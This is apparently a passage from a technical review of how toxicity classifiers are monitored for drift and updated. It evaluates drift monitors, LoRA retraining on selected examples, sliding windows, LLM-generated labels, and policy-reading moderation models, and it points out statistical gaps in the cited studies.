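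There are five families of monitors, two of which use a pair of measures. Every family except the first measures an increase from the reference window to the current one.

| Family | Measure | Needs labels? | Threshold | Later Civil Comments | Jigsaw to DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global text | Jensen-Shannon distance | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity harm | Share of identity attacks | Yes | 0.005 | **0.033** | Not available |
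| | Average identity-attack score | Yes | 0.01 | **0.031** | Not available |
| Uncertainty | Average entropy | No | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Toxic risk | Average predicted toxicity | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | **0.141** |
| | Share predicted toxic | No | Not stated | −0.001 | **0.165** |
| Missed toxicity | Share of all comments that are toxic but pass as harmless | Yes | 0.005 | **0.012** | **0.131** |

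Figures in bold triggered a classifier update. Xin and colleagues conclude that safety-specific monitors detect risks that a global measure misses. The Civil Comments results partly support this, because identity attacks became more common while the overall text changed little.

But the global monitor's failure also depends on its threshold, which even a switch to a different dataset didn't reach. If the only change were the arrival of wholly new runs of characters, about one run in six would have to be new to produce a distance of 0.30. Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as operating choices and give no readings for two samples from the same period, so 0.078 could be normal variation or a clear change.

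The missed-toxicity threshold of 0.005 may be too low for the test. If both windows contained 6,500 comments and the classifier missed toxicity in about 7% of them, chance alone would produce a rise above the threshold about one time in eight. The observed rise of 0.012 is less likely to be due to chance. However, any one of the seven measures can trigger an update, so a false alarm is more likely than it would be with one measure alone.

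The same threshold could be far too high on a real site, because about half of the Civil Comments in this test were toxic. If only 2% of a site's comments are toxic and the classifier catches 85% of them, the toxic comments it misses make up 0.3% of all comments. Recall would have to fall below 60% before that share rose by more than 0.005 (0.5 percentage points). The share also rises when abuse becomes more common, even if recall stays the same.

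The lack of labels is a more serious problem. On later Civil Comments, only monitors that needed human labels triggered, so a live system with only the comments and the classifier's outputs would have raised no alarm. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed moderator decisions, disagreement between models, or lists of risky words instead, but did not test these substitutes.

Random checks provide labels, but slowly. If the classifier misses toxicity in 0.3% of comments, 1,000 checks will find about three cases, and a week of 1,000 checks a day will find about 21. Counts this small vary enough by chance that a modest rise could go unnoticed. A site may therefore need to compare months instead of days, or check more of the comments that seem likely to contain missed abuse and correct for the uneven sampling.

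### Updating on 800 examples

When a monitor triggers, DriftGuard selects 800 labelled examples for retraining, which Xin and colleagues call the hard mix:

- 280 toxic comments to which the classifier gives a low probability of toxicity
- 200 toxic comments about identity groups that the classifier is likely to miss
- 200 harmless comments to which it gives a high probability of toxicity
- 120 comments on which its predictions have high entropy

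DynaHate has no matching identity scores, so other high-ranking examples fill those 200 places. The update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, so the model uses W + BA. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable weights, compared with 589,824 weights in W. The classifier's final layers also remain trainable. The update makes one pass through the 800 examples, in 50 training steps.

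Xin and colleagues compared the hard mix without an update to the hard mix with an update on 800 randomly chosen examples, half toxic and half harmless. The next table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Test data and update | Toxic recall | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Missed toxicity | Implied toxic share | Implied false alarms |
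|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, none | 84.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 50 | 22 |
| Civil Comments, random | 85.0 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 5.0 | 33 | 20 |
| Civil Comments, hard mix | 87.8 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 6.1 | 50 | 21 |
| DynaHate, none | 71.1 | 55.7 | 53.3 | 15.9 | 55 | 63 |
| DynaHate, random | 81.7 | 58.6 | 52.6 | 7.9 | 43 | 70 |
| DynaHate, hard mix | 85.2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 8.1 | 55 | 71 |

The missed-toxicity figures for the random update are inconsistent with the rest. Missed toxicity is the toxic share of the test set multiplied by the share of toxic comments the classifier misses (1 − recall). Dividing missed toxicity by 1 − recall should therefore give the same toxic share for all three updates on the same test set, but the result is much lower for the random update.

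Either the random updates had different test sets or some of their figures are wrong. The other scores make an error in the missed-toxicity figures more likely. The random update's recall and accuracy on Civil Comments imply a macro F1 of about 81.1 if a third of the comments were toxic, but 82.4, the reported value, if half were. On DynaHate, a toxic share of 55% also fits the reported scores better than 43%. If those shares are right, missed toxicity should be about 7.5% on Civil Comments and 10.1% on DynaHate, both worse than with the hard mix. The implied false alarms in the table are based on the same toxic share for all three updates.

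The hard-mix update greatly increased recall on DynaHate, but the classifier also wrongly flagged about 71% of harmless texts, up from 63%, and macro F1 hardly changed. The updated classifier's accuracy was 60%, while labeling every text toxic would have given 55% accuracy and perfect recall.

The update changed the decision threshold as well as the weights. Xin and colleagues chose each classifier's threshold to reach a toxic recall of at least 85% where possible, using the old data for the original classifier and labelled examples of the new data for the updated ones. The hard-mix recall of 85.2% on DynaHate is therefore close to the target the new threshold was chosen to reach.

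A fair test would keep the original weights and choose a new threshold using the same new examples. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from retraining. A crude comparison suggests retraining may have helped. Flagging a random 49% of the comments the original classifier passed would also have raised recall to 85%, but with false alarms at 81% instead of 71%. But lowering the threshold should normally do better than random flagging, so it could come close to the hard mix's results. On Civil Comments, recall rose by three points with no increase in false alarms, so better weights are a more plausible explanation there.

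The evidence that careful selection beats random selection is also limited. For DynaHate, half of the 3,000 available examples were used to choose the threshold. Each method then selected 800 of the remaining 1,500, so any two selections would normally share about half their examples. The published confidence intervals compare the classifier updated on the hard mix only with the classifier before the update, not with one updated on randomly selected examples. There are no results on the original data after the update, so the classifier may have become worse at recognising older abuse.

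Finally, the update needs more than 800 labels. The operator must know which comments are toxic before ranking the toxic ones that the classifier might miss, so DriftGuard used labels for the whole pool of 3,000 on DynaHate. A site could rank unlabelled comments by entropy instead, but that would not find mistakes the classifier makes with confidence, such as "Log off, turnip".

### Retraining on a sliding window

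The simplest response to change is to retrain at regular intervals on recent labelled comments and drop the oldest. Justen and colleagues mention this sliding-window approach as one remedy for the decline they measured. The approach needs no drift monitor, but the operator must choose the window's length. A short window follows new subjects quickly but contains few examples of rare abuse such as threats. A reasonable compromise is to keep older threats in the training set but drop older ordinary comments.

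Old comments remain useful when only the topics have changed, but a change in the site's rules makes some of their labels wrong. A month after a site bans telling people to log off, a 12-month training window still contains 11 months of labels from before the ban. Someone must relabel those comments or remove them.

If the site labels every new comment that no moderator reviewed as harmless, insults that the classifier misses enter the training set as examples of acceptable language, and each round of retraining reinforces the mistake. Random checks of unreviewed comments are the main protection against this.

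Moderators' judgement can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines this with 24,783 tweets and simulated reviewers, including one whose accuracy declines steadily. Since the reviewers are simulated, the experiment doesn't show how quickly real moderators change. A site can check its own moderators by mixing a few old comments into the queue each month and seeing whether they still get the same labels. If the labels change while the rules stay the same, the site should find out why before retraining the classifier.

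### Choosing comments to label, and who labels them

Active learning is meant to reduce labelling costs by selecting the comments that should improve the classifier most. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested it for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. A language model first narrowed 277,902 comments to 25,974 about immigration. Each classifier started with 30 labelled comments and received 50 more in each of ten rounds.

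None of the four selection methods reliably beat random choice. Entropy, which chooses comments with uncertain predictions, did best. With human labels, it raised the final macro F1 by 0.002 to 0.026, depending on the underlying language model. Hakimi and colleagues note that the initial filter may have already done much of the selection. On an unfiltered site where 2% of comments are toxic, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten toxic comments, so selection could help more there.

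Language models can also supply the labels. Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed them negatively. The 25,974 labels cost $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Training on the GPT-5.2 labels gave a higher macro F1 than training on the human labels for three of the four language models, with the best reaching 0.771 compared with 0.726.

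A site still needs people to label some comments. The test comments came from the same period as the training comments, so the experiment does not measure how well GPT-5.2 labels slang that appeared after its own training. All versions of the labelling models also flagged far too many comments about border control. If the labelling model can't detect a new insult, its 25,000 labels will repeat the same mistake, and only human labels will reveal it.

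### Word lists and written policies

A word list is the fastest way to respond to a known insult. A moderator can add "turnip" in the morning and have matching comments in the review queue the same day. But the list will also match comments about vegetables, so a match should prompt a review instead of automatic removal. Franzese and colleagues record the different senses of each word in HALTT. This makes it a better model for a site's list than a column of banned words. An entry could include examples of both meanings, the date when moderators first saw the insult, and a date to check whether people still use it.

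A model that reads a written policy can follow more general instructions. A site could add to its policy that calling a person a vegetable is an insult, or that users may no longer tell others to log off. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach for emerging harms and for sites with too few examples to train a classifier. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave the right verdict on every policy in its prompt for 46.3% of texts. This measure is strict, since a model that was right about 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get a similar score.

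*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test on posts from the social network Bluesky, many of which include images. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 when given the full policy, while Bluesky's own moderation system had 0.22. Bluesky's labels were all correct but covered only 12% of the violations. However, only 27 of the posts broke the rules, so Gemini's recall of 67% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

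Adding specific rules and exceptions to the bare category definitions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. Giving the models past decisions instead of detailed rules worked about as well for Gemini, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost nearly three times as much. Gemma 4, an open model, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that rate, a site with a million comments a day would need about 14 copies of the experimental set-up, although text without images should be faster to process.

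A model may not follow a new policy just because the policy is in its prompt. Given Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts, while the general model it was built from had 0.44. Shieldstral, a model designed to follow different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13. Majumdar and colleagues did not test what happens when a policy changes.

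*LPG* (2026) tests more directly whether models use the policy. For each unsafe text, it removes from the policy only the rule that the text broke, so the right verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised moderation model, did so in only 36%. An operator can run the same test before relying on a policy change, and should also add new rules to see whether the model starts enforcing them.

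A model that works well under one moderation policy may do worse under another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, reports that the model SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B had an F1 of 62.5 on one group of policies and 39.5 on a second group, whose policies were held out of the benchmark's training data.

Several recent systems try to make policy changes easier to apply:

- *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that keeps its models fixed and adapts to new rules by changing a library of past cases.
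- *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) separates a model that describes content from one that applies the policy. A policy model trained without any real violating examples came within 0.2% of the F1 of a model trained on the full data.
- *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a program that searches the web and drafts the policy itself. Its drafts provided much of the benefit of expert-written sections in several subject areas.

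The last approach could help a model recognise slang that appeared after its training, if people have explained that slang online. It cannot help with an insult that nobody has written about, and someone still has to decide whether the draft matches the site's rules.

Which response suits a site depends on what has changed. The table applies each one to three examples.

| Response | "Turnip" becomes an insult | The site bans telling people to log off | A cookery forum opens |
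|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Works the same day, with false alarms about vegetables | Catches known phrases only | No help |
| Sliding-window retraining | Works once there are enough labelled examples | Needs new labels for old comments | Works once there are labelled cookery comments |
| Light fine-tuning on selected comments | Works with fewer examples, if the selection finds them | Works if the examples follow the new rule | May help if the classifier makes mistakes there |
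| Policy-reading model | Works if the policy or the model includes the new meaning | Can work immediately, but needs testing | Often needs no change |

A site can combine these responses. It might use a word list on the first day and a revised policy within the week, then later retrain its cheaper classifier on the labels from both.

### Refitting the detector after an update

Retraining the classifier also changes any novelty score that uses its outputs or internal vectors. Suppose a detector measures distance along one axis, where familiar comments have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.96 flags 5% of them. If retraining doubles the scale of the vectors, the same threshold flags 33% of the same comments.

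Confidence scores can also shift in the opposite direction. In Hakimi and colleagues' experiment, classifiers trained on human labels had more than 90% confidence in 2% to 14% of their mistakes. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5. If a site switched from human labels to these cheaper ones and kept its old confidence threshold, fewer of the classifier's mistakes would reach moderators.

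Updating the classifier does not change the perplexity from a separate language model, or an autoencoder's error if its input vectors come from a separate, fixed model. But both detectors still measure familiarity against the old training data. After the classifier has learned from cookery comments, they will keep flagging comments about bread until the developer adds the cookery comments to their reference data.

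The detector's reference data should represent the language the classifier has learned, rather than just recent comments. If a developer adds a month of unreviewed comments to this data without retraining the classifier, the detector will start to treat insults such as "Log off, turnip" as familiar while the classifier still misses them.

A full update therefore includes the detector and the batch monitors:

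1. Train the new classifier, keeping some recent labelled comments out of the training set.
2. Choose its toxicity threshold on part of those held-out comments. Test it on the rest and on an older test set, to check that it hasn't forgotten earlier kinds of abuse.
3. Run the reference comments through the new classifier and recompute the averages, covariances and stored neighbours that the detector uses.
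4. Choose new novelty and confidence thresholds on held-out comments. Comments from the training set would look too familiar and make the thresholds too strict.
5. Recompute the batch monitors' reference values with the new classifier. Otherwise an entropy monitor may trigger because the model changed, even if the comments did not.
6. Run the old and new systems side by side for several days, and have moderators check a sample of the comments on which they disagree.

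The operator should also keep a copy of the original classifier and its reference window. If every update resets the monitors, they compare each new window only with the latest reference, and a gradual change over several years may never exceed a threshold. Running the old copy on a small random sample each month gives a fixed measure of how far the site's language has changed.
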